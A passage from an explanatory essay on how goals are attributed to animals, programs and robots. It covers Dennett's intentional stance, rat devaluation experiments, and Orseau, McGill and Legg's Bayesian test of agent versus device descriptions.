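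Okasha thinks Nagel has a strong case about the tadpole. He suggests a looser requirement, that the system has an inner state which represents the endpoint and helps to produce the process. Such a state need not be conscious. A system could compare the represented endpoint with its actual condition and then change that condition to reduce the difference. Whether genes represent an adult frog even in this sense is controversial, so the tadpole may not have a goal.

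A state like wanting also has to be paired with a state that supplies information, which Bennett calls registration. He treats belief as one kind of registration and desire as one kind of goal, so an animal too simple to have beliefs can still register facts and pursue goals. He thinks belief differs from simpler registration in degree. He admits that he has probably described the difference wrongly, but considers it far less important than the structure the two share.

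Registration in Butterfill and Apperly's later sense is cruder than belief in one respect. A man may believe that his neighbour is in the kitchen without believing that the burglar is there, even if his neighbour is the burglar. A registration of this kind cannot capture that difference, because it relates him to the person regardless of how he thinks of that person. Brozzo adds that Butterfill and Apperly offer registrations as tools for predicting behaviour, which need not be part of anyone's psychology. Bennett's registrations must be part of the animal's psychology, because he thinks a fact about the surroundings can explain what an animal does only if that fact has somehow affected the animal. Bennett's notion is therefore the relevant one for explaining what produces a movement.

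### Acting without thinking about reasons

An animal with both kinds of state may still not know why its action is sensible. Butterfill (2001) argues in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* that acting without this knowledge is one of two ways of acting with a purpose. Someone who sees that the last bus is about to leave may start running. She might reach the door in time, or the driver might see her and wait, but she may not have either possibility in mind. Her running has a purpose, and there are good reasons for it, but her awareness of those reasons is not why she runs. Butterfill calls such actions "information-based but unreflective" and contrasts them with actions done for reasons.

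The distinction comes from a dispute about what makes something a person's reason. Ashwin buys Sarah lilies to cheer her up. She likes lilies, and she likes being given any flowers. Philosophers Butterfill calls Mentalists say Ashwin's state of mind determines which of these facts was his reason. Teleologists say it depends on how actions like his normally succeed. If buying flowers has worked in the past because people liked the particular flowers, Sarah's liking lilies is his reason, whether or not he has thought about it.

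Butterfill concludes that each side is right about a different kind of action. Rats act purposively but show no sign of reflecting on reasons, so the Mentalist account cannot cover them. The Teleologist account has trouble with Tom, who overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger Ayesha even though he knows that bad driving won't impress her. His action has a purpose but is irrational by his own standards, and the account cannot explain this irrationality because it leaves those standards out.

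Butterfill explains why a rat presses a lever for sugar solution by saying that the rat intends to get the solution. By Brozzo's standard, this would be a proto-intention at most. The rat needs a state directed at the sugar and some sensitivity to what pressing does, but it doesn't need a view about whether pressing is reasonable.

### How a movement gets its goal

These accounts suggest an order in which goal status can pass from a state to what the state produces. This is inheritance, and it has four steps:

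1. A system has a state directed at an outcome, G.
2. G is a goal of the system because the state is directed at it.
3. The state produces a movement, guided by information about what would bring G about, so the movement is directed at G.
4. Some intermediate outcome serves G and is therefore a subgoal.

When a woman reaches for her tea, the goal G might be to drink it, and having the cup in her hand would be a subgoal.

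The first step fails if there is no such state. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the leg swings, but the reflex does not depend on any state directed at where the foot ends up. The second step fails if a state represents an outcome but is not directed at bringing it about. A rat that remembers being ill may have a state that represents illness, but illness is not the rat's goal.

At the third step, an outcome can come about by accident. Suppose the woman wants her cup closer, and her elbow happens to jog the table, sliding the cup towards her. She has the state and gets the outcome, but the state did not produce the movement. It also isn't enough for the state to cause the movement. Butterfill imagines a driver whose desire to impress Ayesha throws him into such a frenzy that he overtakes on blind impulse, with no purpose. His desire causes the manoeuvre without guiding it. Philosophers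 have found it hard to say how the state must cause the movement, and requiring guidance by information is only the start of an answer.

The fourth step depends on what the system registers as well as on what helps. If the woman fills the kettle without knowing that she has run out of tea, a full kettle is still her subgoal, although it will not get her any tea. The local power station helps her to make tea, but keeping it running is not her subgoal. A subgoal can also lapse while the behaviour continues, as when she has decided to drink water instead but switches the kettle on out of habit.

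### Making the food unattractive

As long as a rat wants the food it gets by pressing a lever, an observer can't tell by watching whether it presses to get the food or out of habit. In the first case, the rat has some state directed at the food. In the second, earlier rewards have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, and the food is not part of what the rat has learned.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, distinguished between these possibilities by changing the value of the food. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them another food that did not depend on pressing. In the first experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in the second they alternated within each session. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group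 an aversion to the other food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever without delivering any food, which is called an extinction test.

In both experiments, rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the controls. Since no food arrived during the test, they can't have been reacting to an unpleasant result of pressing. A general effect of the treatment doesn't explain the difference either, because the controls had also acquired an aversion, and later tests confirmed that it was about as strong. The rats must have retained something about which food pressing had brought them. If they had learned only to press when they saw the lever, the aversion would have made no difference to their pressing until the food reappeared.

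Butterfill describes a rat that seems to do the opposite. It learns to press a lever for sugar solution, becomes ill, and then has no contact with the solution until the test. At first it presses as vigorously as a rat that still likes sugar, and it stops only after encountering the solution again. Butterfill takes this as evidence that the rat acts purposively, because if it merely associated pressing with the solution, its new aversion should have reduced its pressing from the start.

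An experiment reviewed in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) helps to reconcile the two results. Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats in one session to press a lever for sucrose and made them ill once with an injection of lithium chloride. In the extinction test that followed, only rats that had tasted the sucrose again since their illness pressed less. The rats in the 1981 study had eaten the pellets over several pairings with illness, so they had been able to discover that they no longer liked them. Balleine and colleagues call this discovery *incentive learning*. Similarly, a person who was sick after eating oysters might order them again and find out only at the first mouthful that she can't stand them.

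The second tasting also addresses a doubt about Butterfill's example, which is that a rat pressing merely out of habit would keep pressing after its illness and might stop once pressing produced something nasty. In the incentive-learning experiments, the rats tasted the sucrose before the test, and pressing produced none during it. The tasting apparently changed the value the rats had stored for sucrose, and this value then affected how much they pressed.

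The 2005 paper's own results are more complicated. Balleine and colleagues trained sixteen rats to perform two actions in sequence for sucrose. Half pulled a chain and then pressed a lever, and half did the reverse. Eight rats received lithium chloride immediately after a 30-minute session with sucrose, and the other eight received it six hours later, too late to turn them against the sucrose. During that session, the two groups performed the first action at similar rates (5.8 and 5.5 times a minute), and likewise the second (6.9 and 6.5). In the next day's extinction test, the immediately injected rats performed the second action less than the other rats did, but the groups did not differ reliably on the first.

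In a second experiment, all the rats received the injection immediately, and half of them then tasted sucrose again. The rats that tasted it again performed the first action less than the others did, but the extra taste did not affect the second action. Balleine and colleagues infer that two processes are involved. An action close to the food loses its appeal without further tasting, through a Pavlovian process, the sort of learning by which signals of food come to affect behaviour. An action further from the food depends on the value the rat has learned by experience. The first action looks more like a subgoal in the sense of the fourth step, because its frequency depended on what the rats had found out about the final outcome. Less pressing can therefore reflect different inner states.

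Sometimes devaluing the food doesn't reduce pressing at all. *Stimulus control of habits* reports an experiment in which rats had learned to press a particular lever in the presence of a particular signal. During lithium treatment, they came to eat far fewer sucrose pellets than untreated rats, so they had the chance to learn that they disliked them. Yet in the extinction test, where pressing delivered no pellets, they pressed as much as the untreated rats and still chose the correct lever. They pressed less only when pressing delivered pellets again. These rats had been as successful in training as rats that pass the devaluation test, but their pressing did not depend on wanting the pellets.

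A rat that passes the test by no longer pressing for sucrose might have wanted those pellets in particular or sweetness in general. Further tests would have to devalue one without the other to tell which. According to Okasha, for an action to be goal-directed, Dickinson also requires the animal to be sensitive to the causal relation between its action and the reward, so that it can learn when a different action starts to produce the food. Dickinson argues that rats meet this condition too. Okasha considers it too demanding, because an animal might act on states like belief and desire without being able to learn how rewards depend on actions.

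### Is the explanation circular?

Saying that a rat presses a lever because it wants sucrose explains nothing if the only evidence that it wants sucrose is that it presses. This objection applies to any proto-attitude that observers know only from behaviour, and it would be a good objection to someone who had seen only the training sessions.

The devaluation experiments avoid it because they infer a state from one kind of behaviour and use that state to explain another. If a rat leaves sucrose pellets uneaten, the experimenters infer that it has lost its taste for them. They then use this loss to predict how often the rat will press a lever when there are no pellets. The prediction could have failed, and it did for rats that pressed out of habit. Similarly, an engineer might infer from one deflected compass that there is a magnet under a table, and then predict what a second compass will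 do.

Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, addresses a broader version of the problem, the mutual dependence of belief and desire that Dennett accepted. Without further limits, an observer could make almost any desire fit an animal's behaviour by adjusting the belief. She could say that the animal screamed because it wanted to eat an eagle and thought the scream would make the eagle fall dead. Bennett uses two constraints to exclude such explanations. An animal's beliefs must be related to its surroundings and to what its senses can detect. Its basic desires must also stay fairly constant, except when something like a large meal changes them, so that a desire attributed on one occasion can be tested against later behaviour.

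Bennett's *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* describes the step from behaviour to mental states as an inference to the best explanation. Positing a state is justified when it explains something that simpler accounts do not. Suppose one hypothesis credits an animal with the concepts of one, two and three, and another adds the concept of four, plus a blockage that nearly always prevents the animal from using it. If both predict the same behaviour, Bennett prefers the first, unless a wider theory of how the animal thinks justifies the extra complexity. By the same reasoning, a proto-attitude that made no difference to any prediction would not be worth positing.

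One can accept explanations in terms of desire while denying that they always refer to an inner state. *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) develops this view from remarks by Dennett. Some fungi catch roundworms by strangling them with a small loop, which they produce when a worm rubs against them. No state in the fungus seems to act as a desire, but Chandler would say that the fungus *tacitly* desires to kill the worm, because killing worms is the function of the loop. On this view, goals can come from functions without the first step of inheritance. The view may suit the fungus, but it leaves out something about the rats in the incentive-learning experiments. The history that gave lever-pressing its function was the same for every rat, yet those that had tasted the sucrose again pressed less. The difference must lie in some state that the taste had changed.

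The experiments support a claim about what the state does, which is all that the first three steps of inheritance require. They don't show what the state is like inside the rat's brain, or whether it should be called a desire. Okasha points out that no experiment on behaviour could distinguish an animal that really acted on beliefs and desires from one that behaved in every respect as if it did.

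### Fact, bias or useful fiction

Okasha asks whether statements about animals' goals are objective facts, products of a human bias, or descriptions that are useful without being literally true. His answer, which he calls provisional, varies with the kind of statement.

He thinks some animals probably have real goals that come from states like belief and desire. If inner representations cause much of what people do, then evolutionary continuity and the similarity of nervous systems are good reasons to expect the same in other species. He discusses Carolyn Ristau's work on piping plovers, which feign a broken wing to draw predators away from their young and adjust the display to the predator's position and movement. Ristau concluded that the plover wants to lead the intruder away. Scrub jays delay hiding food while other birds are watching, and the psychologists who studied them also rejected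 explanations that left out beliefs and desires.

Other attributions are mistakes. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it, and seem to scan the terrain first as if planning a route. Experiments showed that a spider chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of vision. Okasha regards explaining this behaviour by beliefs and desires as anthropomorphic and thinks it hinders our understanding of the spider. The rule explains the detours without a plan, though the spider might still have some simpler state directed at the prey. Okasha does not expect exact behavioural criteria for such cases. Flexibility, novelty and learning are all relevant, but he thinks researchers will always need some judgement.

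Okasha is more sceptical about the broad class of processes that Nagel and others called goal-directed, which includes a tadpole's growth and the regulation of body temperature as well as hunting. These processes work in very different ways. People may group them together only because each reminds them of an agent pursuing an aim, and psychologists have found that humans tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none. He thinks the class could be a natural one only if its members shared an inner mechanism, and he considers a representation of the endpoint the most promising candidate.

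The useful fictions come from evolutionary biology. A biologist may say that a female rat kills her malformed pups because she knows they will not survive and does not want to waste resources on them. This explains why the behaviour evolved, not what is going on in the rat, so a devaluation test would be irrelevant. Okasha defends this way of talking because an organism's traits have mostly evolved to serve one overall end, its own reproductive success, and this unity makes it reasonable to treat the whole animal as an agent.

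The fiction that an organism is a single agent with a single goal is misleading when parts of its behaviour serve conflicting goals. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to swallow it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. By day the ant forages in ways that help it survive, so a biologist who assumed it had a single goal couldn't make sense of the climb.

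## The chess program: predicting from assumed beliefs and desires

Dennett's first example of the intentional stance, in 1971, was a person playing against a chess program. He argued that she should treat the program much as she would treat an intelligent human opponent, even though its workings are not hidden and anyone with a copy of the code and enough patience could work out its next move by hand.

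Dennett considers how someone playing chess against a computer could predict its moves. From the physical stance, she would trace the effects of each input through the circuits until the machine printed its reply, which would work in principle but be pointless labour. From the design stance, she would follow the program's instructions, but by 1971 the best programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. Her best hope is to work out the most rational move, given the rules and goals of chess, and expect the machine to make it. She might still use the design stance to improve the program and the physical stance to repair the computer.

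Dennett uses "rational" to mean only that the machine's design is the best one for its goals, within constraints such as the rules of the game. The best move also depends on the machine's information. For example, if it has information indicating that its opponent cannot see four moves ahead, it may have reason to set a trap five moves deep.

### One position

Suppose the program is playing White and it is White's turn. Its king is in the corner, on h1, behind a pawn on h2. It has two more pawns, on a7 and b7, each one step from the far edge of the board, where a pawn turns into a stronger piece. The human player has a king on h7, a rook on e8 and a pawn on h3, which stops the pawn on h2 from advancing. She can predict the program's move as follows:

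1. She lists the legal moves. Either of the advanced pawns can step forward and become a queen, rook, bishop or knight, which makes eight moves. The king can step to g1, but not to g2, because her pawn guards that square. There are nine legal moves in all.
2. She assumes that the program wants to win.
3. She assumes that it has registered where the pieces are and sees her threat, which is to move her rook to e1. If the king is still on h1, that is checkmate.
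4. She compares the moves. A new queen on a8 or b8 could neither capture a rook on e1 nor get between the rook and the king, and the weaker pieces could not either. All eight pawn moves therefore lose at once. If the king goes to g1, it can answer the rook's check by stepping to f2, and the program will soon have a queen.
5. She predicts that the king will go to g1.

None of these steps involves the program's code. They do depend on the third assumption, because a program that wanted to win but had missed the threat would probably take a queen immediately. If the program does take the queen, the player will have to revise an assumption. Dennett observes that people revise their view of what a system knew, or of how it weighs its goals, before they question its rationality. The player would probably conclude that the program had overlooked her rook. A program that wanted to lose would have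 made the same blunder, but it would also deliberately lose games in which every threat was easy to see.

Few positions are this clear. Dennett later estimated that the intentional stance can usually rule out only ninety per cent of the legal moves, which would leave three candidates out of thirty. To predict the program's move, the player also has to be good enough at chess to find the best move herself. Today's programs are far stronger than any human, so she will often fail to predict their individual moves, though she can be almost certain they will beat her.

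### A queen that comes out early

In *Brainstorms*, Dennett (1981) describes a chess programmer who criticised a rival program by saying that it thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful to opponents, who could expect to chase the queen around the board. But the program contained no statement, in any form, that the queen should come out early.

A chess program could come to bring its queen out early because of a rule that does not mention queens. Suppose it scores positions partly by counting the squares its pieces attack. A queen in the open attacks more squares than any other piece, so moves that bring it out early get high scores. Someone reading the code would find no preference about the queen, and might not foresee the habit from the counting rule alone.

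According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's "True Believers", Dennett recommends attributing beliefs and desires before looking for inner representations. Once the intentional strategy works on an object, we try to interpret some of its inner states as representations, and a state can count as one only because of its role in regulating the object's behaviour. Failing to find a stored sentence about the queen is therefore weak evidence against the programmer's remark. Deleting the counting rule and checking whether the queen stays on its starting square would be more informative.

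The example does not show that goals are never written down. A program may contain an instruction to give checkmate the highest possible score, and a reader of the code could find the goal of winning there.

### Patterns and noise

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that beliefs and desires are patterns in behaviour, and that such patterns can be real even if nothing inside the system has the same structure. On this view, a pattern in the program's play can make the programmer's remark true even if nothing in the program represents the goal of bringing the queen out early.

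Dennett begins with a simpler pattern. A computer prints ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to form five black bars. It then adds noise by changing some of the dots at random. Dennett shows six such pictures with different amounts of noise. The bars are nearly perfect in one and have disappeared in another.

One could send someone an exact copy of a picture by stating the colour of each dot in turn, which takes 900 bits. Dennett calls this description the bit map. One could also say "ten black, ten white, and so on", and then list the exceptions. By his definition, data contain a real pattern if some description of them takes fewer bits than the bit map, even if nobody ever finds that description. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had defined a random series as one with no description shorter than the series itself.

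We can use information theory to calculate the saving. If a fraction *p* of the 900 dots is the wrong colour, an efficient code needs about 900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)] bits to identify them, plus a few dozen to describe the bars.

| Dots of the wrong colour | Bits needed to identify them |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 33% | 823 |
| 50% | 900 |

At 25 per cent noise, the description still saves space, so the bars are really there. At 50 per cent it saves none, and Dennett thinks it is close to self-contradictory to say that the picture contains a pattern nobody could discern.

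Sometimes it is enough to say that the picture shows bars with 25 per cent noise, or simply that it shows bars, without copying it exactly. A simple description with many errors can be more useful than a complicated one with few, depending on how serious the errors are and how much time there is to calculate. Dennett thinks that everyday talk of beliefs and desires is useful in the same way. It describes people as more orderly than they are, but it lets anyone predict that a man will duck when a brick comes at him.

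He applies this to chess by way of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off in steps. If exactly three of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell is on at the next step. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is, and otherwise it goes off. It is possible in principle to build a general-purpose computer in this grid that could run a chess program. One estimate for a self-reproducing machine of this kind is about ten trillion cells. Because every cell is visible and the rule has no exceptions, an observer could calculate the next chess move with certainty by following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. She could instead work out White's best move in her head and expect the program to play it. This method is useful even though nothing is hidden, because it is much quicker, but it is also riskier, since the program may play badly or stray debris may break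 the machine.

*Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data science complicates Dennett's interpretation of high-level models as compressed versions of a system's fine-grained behaviour, and undermines the usual case for real patterns. The two examples at least differ, because the description of the bars, with its exceptions, lets someone redraw every dot, while "White wants to win" does not let anyone recover the state of every cell. Dennett can reply that people often want only an inexact copy. He then needs some way other than counting bits to decide which losses of detail are acceptable, and he appeals to the observer's purposes.

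### Two interpreters of one person

If people accept some noise in a pattern, they can disagree about which parts of the data are noise. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but spends longer on each bet. If both patterns are real, both men get rich, and Jones may get richer because he can place more bets.

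Dennett then has them interpret a person, Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires but idealise her in slightly different ways, so their predictions sometimes differ. They might disagree about whether she will order steak or lobster, or whether she will take her own life. Each treats his own mistakes as noise. Over many predictions, each is right in some of the disputed cases, and neither finds a pattern in his mistakes that would help him improve. Dennett concludes that two such interpretations could differ substantially and that no deeper fact would make one of them the correct account of what Ella believes.

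This goes further than the view of the philosopher Donald Davidson, who compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. The choice of scale makes no difference to a weather forecast, but Jones and Brown disagree about what Ella will do.

Dennett claims only that two interpretations can remain equally good indefinitely, not that every interpretation is as good as any other. Some can be defended only by inventing ever stranger beliefs, such as that someone holding a loaded gun took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil. In many cases, one interpretation may also turn out to fit new evidence better. He grants that a close look at the moments before Ella acts would favour the interpreter whose prediction was about to come true, but he counts that as leaving the intentional stance for a lower one. Someone who thinks that desires are brain states will not accept this,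 because she thinks the answer lies at the lower level.

Dennett thought Bennett disagreed with him here and held that we can always say quite precisely what a creature believes and wants. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) replies that Dennett misread him. He finds Dennett's case for some indeterminacy unanswerable and says he has no idea how much there is. He also agrees that if no evidence could settle whether an animal believes one thing or another, there is no hidden fact about which one it believes.

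Bennett's disagreements with Dennett are about how to reach an interpretation. He thinks Dennett makes it sound too much like guesswork, and that it would be more disciplined to attribute a goal only when it unifies behaviour that no single mechanism accounts for. He would also prefer to drop the word "stance", because it makes Dennett seem less of a realist than he is. Critics tend to merge the question of whether statements such as "the fox wants to eat" are true with the question of whether the noun "desires" names any items. Bennett separates them, because such statements could be solidly true even if there were no such items.

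Dennett and Bennett also disagree about what makes an action a mistake. Suppose an animal snaps at flies, and sometimes at fly-sized pieces of bark blown past by the wind. Does it mistake the bark for a fly, or does it correctly believe each time that it is catching something small and dark? Dennett thinks that only facts about what evolution selected the behaviour for can justify calling it a mistake. Bennett would look at the rest of the animal's behaviour. If it also catches flies in other ways, and passes up every other chance to eat bark, then it is after flies and snapped at the bark by mistake. Bennett's method also works for a chess program that captures a pawn and loses its queen as a result. If the program protects its queen in other games and gives up pawns to do so, it probably misjudged the capture.

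### A machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block raised a different worry in 1981 when he imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. Whatever someone types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. An observer could predict it very well by treating it as an intelligent speaker, even though it only looks up stored replies. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

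Dennett answers that such a machine could not exist. The number of possible conversations grows so quickly with their length that no physical device could hold them all. Real systems have limited resources, so one that keeps replying sensibly to new questions must be doing more than looking up stored answers.

This is a good reply about conversation, but chess has small tables of the kind Block described. Programmers have worked backwards from checkmate to compile tables that give the outcome of every position with seven pieces or fewer, apart from a few special cases. The position with the threatened checkmate has seven pieces, so a program that used such a table would move its king to g1, as the player predicted, without calculating the rook's threat. The intentional stance can therefore predict the moves of a lookup table in these positions.

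Dennett could accept this and say that the table's moves really are organised around winning, and that whoever compiled the table did the calculating in advance. An observer can test whether a program is relying on the table by giving it a position with eight pieces, for which the table has no entry. No such test is possible with Block's imaginary machine within its hour. If what that machine lacks is important, then Dennett's claim that a reliably predictable system is a believer in the fullest sense is false, even if no one could ever build the machine.

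### Useful or true

Saying that a chess program wants to win may be just a convenient fiction. Many useful descriptions are false. For example, engineers use Newton's mechanics although Einstein's is more accurate, and economists assume that buyers know every price.

Dennett replies that a sailor off the coast of Maine does better with an up-to-date nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas because the chart accurately represents the coast. Likewise, he argues, people deal with one another better by thinking about beliefs and desires than by consulting astrology. The philosopher Richard Rorty might say that this success is only something people agree to see. Dennett answers that nobody has ever got rich by betting on astrological patterns, only by selling them to others, and that predictions that beat chance must depend on some order in the world.

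The reply shows that the program's moves follow a pattern, which anyone could confirm by betting on them, but not that the pattern comes from inner states resembling a human desire. Dennett says that one can doubt there is a matching pattern inside a system without doubting the pattern in its behaviour. Many small processes shaped by selection can produce a pattern in behaviour, just as birds' wings conform to aerodynamic principles that are written nowhere in the bird. Fodor expects to find a matching inner pattern, and Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to find a better one that will replace talk of beliefs. Dennett thinks both expectations go beyond the evidence. A critic who uses "desire" for a particular kind of inner state can accept all of this and still deny that the program has desires.

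### Players who make mistakes

The intentional stance assumes that a system is rational, but real systems often fall short of this. The psychologist Peter Wason showed people four cards marked E, K, 4 and 7, and asked which ones they needed to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is E and 7, but most people choose E and 4, or E alone.

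Dennett's defence is that a player can lower her estimate of a program's rationality and still predict its moves. The remark about the queen does this while keeping the language of belief, since it attributes to the program a bad opinion and moves that are sensible given that opinion. If a system is too erratic for any such adjustment, Dennett would switch to a kind of design stance and predict its behaviour from its known quirks. He thinks that in such cases there may be no fact about exactly what the system believes. But he cannot give up the assumption of rationality entirely, because knowing a system's beliefs would not help anyone predict its behaviour if it might do anything given those beliefs.

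How much we can predict from this assumption depends on what "rational" means. Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011, first published in 1981) points out that Dennett leaves the full answer to a theory nobody has yet worked out. This matters little in chess, because the rules define winning and largely determine which moves are good. Dennett calls the chess computer's rationality "pinched and artificial". It is much harder to say what the most rational action would be for a household robot.

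Datteri (2026) argues in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* that the intentional stance combines two attributions that an observer can make separately: that a system has beliefs and desires, and that it acts rationally on them.

An observer can assume that a system is rational without attributing beliefs or desires to it, using what the psychologist John Anderson called rational analysis. She specifies the system's goal, models its environment, makes minimal assumptions about its computing limits, and derives the behaviour that would best achieve the goal. She then compares this prediction with what the system does. She makes no claim about how the system arrives at its behaviour, so she could apply the method to a thermostat without saying that the thermostat wants anything.

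She can also attribute beliefs and desires without assuming that the system is rational. If a robot vacuum cleaner's battery is low, she might think that it wants to recharge and believes its dock is in the kitchen. She can't predict what it will do from these attributions alone. She could add that it will do whatever is most rational, or she could add a fixed rule that whenever it wants to recharge and believes the dock is in a certain room, it turns towards that room. With either addition, she would predict a turn towards the kitchen. But she might also have a rule that the robot spins round once and stops under some conditions, which she could not have predicted by assuming it is rational. She could even predict its behaviour using a rule that it commits a fallacy, such as concluding that today is Friday because it is laundry day and every Friday is laundry day.

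According to Datteri, research on how people see robots has mostly tested only whether people attribute mental states to them. The most developed questionnaire shows people 34 short scenes, each in three photographs, of a humanoid robot called iCub. In one scene the robot leans towards an opponent's cards, and participants move a slider to indicate whether it was trying to cheat or briefly lost its balance. Choosing cheating may show that a participant attributes a desire to cheat to the robot, but not whether she expects it to act sensibly on that desire. Such expectations affect what people do around machines. For example, a pedestrian who thinks that a driverless car wants to avoid hurting her still has to judge whether it will stop.

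To study how people attribute rationality, researchers would need at least a precise definition of it, even if a narrow one. Datteri's model is the experiment in which one-year-olds watched a circle jump over an obstacle, where rational behaviour meant taking the shortest path that avoids obstacles. He leaves open whether researchers can adapt the task to robots. They might put a box between the vacuum cleaner and the kitchen and ask people what will happen next. People who expect the robot to act rationally should predict a detour, while those who think it only follows the fixed rule should predict a collision. The researchers would also have to ask whether people thought the robot could detect the box, because someone who thought it was rational but unable to detect the box would also predict a collision.

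## A dot moving in a grid: calculating how well a goal explains behaviour

If a robot vacuum cleaner goes round a box on its way to the kitchen, that is some evidence that it is heading for its dock and not just following a fixed rule. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) proposed a way to calculate how strong such evidence is.

"Agents and Devices: A Relative Definition of Agency" describes systems in two ways. A *device* has a rule that links its inputs to its outputs. An *agent* has a goal, and its outputs are roughly the ones that would best achieve it. Both descriptions can apply to the same object, so the paper compares how well they explain its behaviour. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is cold" and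 "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The Go program AlphaGo contains a neural network that can play well without searching ahead. A description of this network as a device is mostly a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is very short. On this approach, a system can therefore count as an agent even if it only reacts to the current position.

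### Device or agent

Orseau and colleagues compare the two descriptions using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

*A* is the probability of the system's outputs under the agent hypotheses, taken together. *D* is the corresponding probability under the device hypotheses. The formula assumes that the observer initially considered the two families equally likely.

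To calculate *A*, the observer lists the goals the system might have. For each goal, she calculates the probability that an agent with that goal would produce these outputs. She then averages the results, giving more weight to goals that seemed more plausible beforehand. She calculates *D* in the same way from a list of rules. Real agents make mistakes, so the model agent takes one of the best available actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The observer doesn't need to know ε, because the method averages over its possible values.

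In a simple example, a dot moves along a corridor of seven cells, numbered from left to right. It moves one cell left or right at each step, and a run ends if it reaches cell 4. One hypothesis is that the dot always tries to move right, and the other is that it heads for cell 4. Each has a prior probability of 0.5, and under either one the dot moves the wrong way 10 per cent of the time. An observer starts one run in cell 1 and another in cell 2, and sees five moves in total, all to the right. She then starts a third run in cell 6.

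| What the dot does | Probability if it always moves right | Probability if it heads for cell 4 | Updated probability that it heads for cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five right moves from cells 1 to 3 | 0.9⁵ = 0.59 | 0.9⁵ = 0.59 | 0.5 |
| Then one left move from cell 6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Then one left move from cell 5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

The first five moves leave the odds even because they are equally likely under both hypotheses, and thousands more like them would not change the odds. A single move from the other side of cell 4 is far more informative. If the dot had moved right from cell 6, the probability of the goal hypothesis would have fallen to 0.1.

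In the full method, the observer compares families of hypotheses. Suppose she allows any of the seven cells as a goal, and any rule that assigns a direction to each cell. Ignoring the noise, two of the seven goals, cells 4 and 5, fit what she has seen by the time the dot leaves cell 6. The dot has moved from four different cells, so one rule in sixteen fits. If she weights the members of each family equally, the probability that the dot is an agent is (2/7) / (2/7 + 1/16), or about 0.82. The agent family does better because it allows fewer patterns of movement, and the dot followed one of them. The observer still doesn't know whether the goal is cell 4 or cell 5.

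### Results from the grid

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a yellow triangle in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An experimenter could steer the triangle along any path. The agent hypotheses covered only four goals, one for each balloon. Under each device rule, the triangle's next move depended on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. There were 24 such situations, which allowed about 280 trillion noise-free rules.

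The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each family assigned to the moves. A lower figure means a better explanation, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
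| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The direct path favours the agent description by about 940 to 1. The wandering path to the blue balloon favours it by nearly 100,000 to 1, despite the wasted steps, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and few reactive rules would have led there.

On another path, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then changed course for the green one. Treating it as an agent with one fixed goal explained this badly (92.14), and treating it as a device explained it better (64.49). When the experimenters allowed the agent to change its goal occasionally, its figure improved to 30.30. The triangle therefore looked like an agent only when the hypotheses included one that could change its goal.

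The wall-following path raises a similar issue. Avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals, though someone might say that the triangle wants to do so. The authors think the path stops looking purposeful once one sees that the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" accounts for it. Bennett would agree, since one mechanism explains the whole path.

For the random path, the method gives a 92 per cent probability that the triangle is a device. But guessing each move at one in four would score about 138.6, which is better than either family. The 92 per cent means only that the device family did slightly less badly than the other, and the final probability alone doesn't show that both did worse than guessing.

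### A utility function for any behaviour

The balloon experiments limited the agent to four goals. Without some limit of this kind, a goal can explain anything.

A *utility function* is a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents what a system is pursuing. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose 20 moves for the dot in the corridor. An observer could write a utility function that awards a point for each move that matches the sequence. A perfect maximiser of this function would make exactly those 20 moves, so the function "explains" them completely. The observer could write a matching function for any other sequence. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) gives the examples of a broken thermostat whose goal could be to set the room to 20 degrees, which it always does, and a rock whose goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock.

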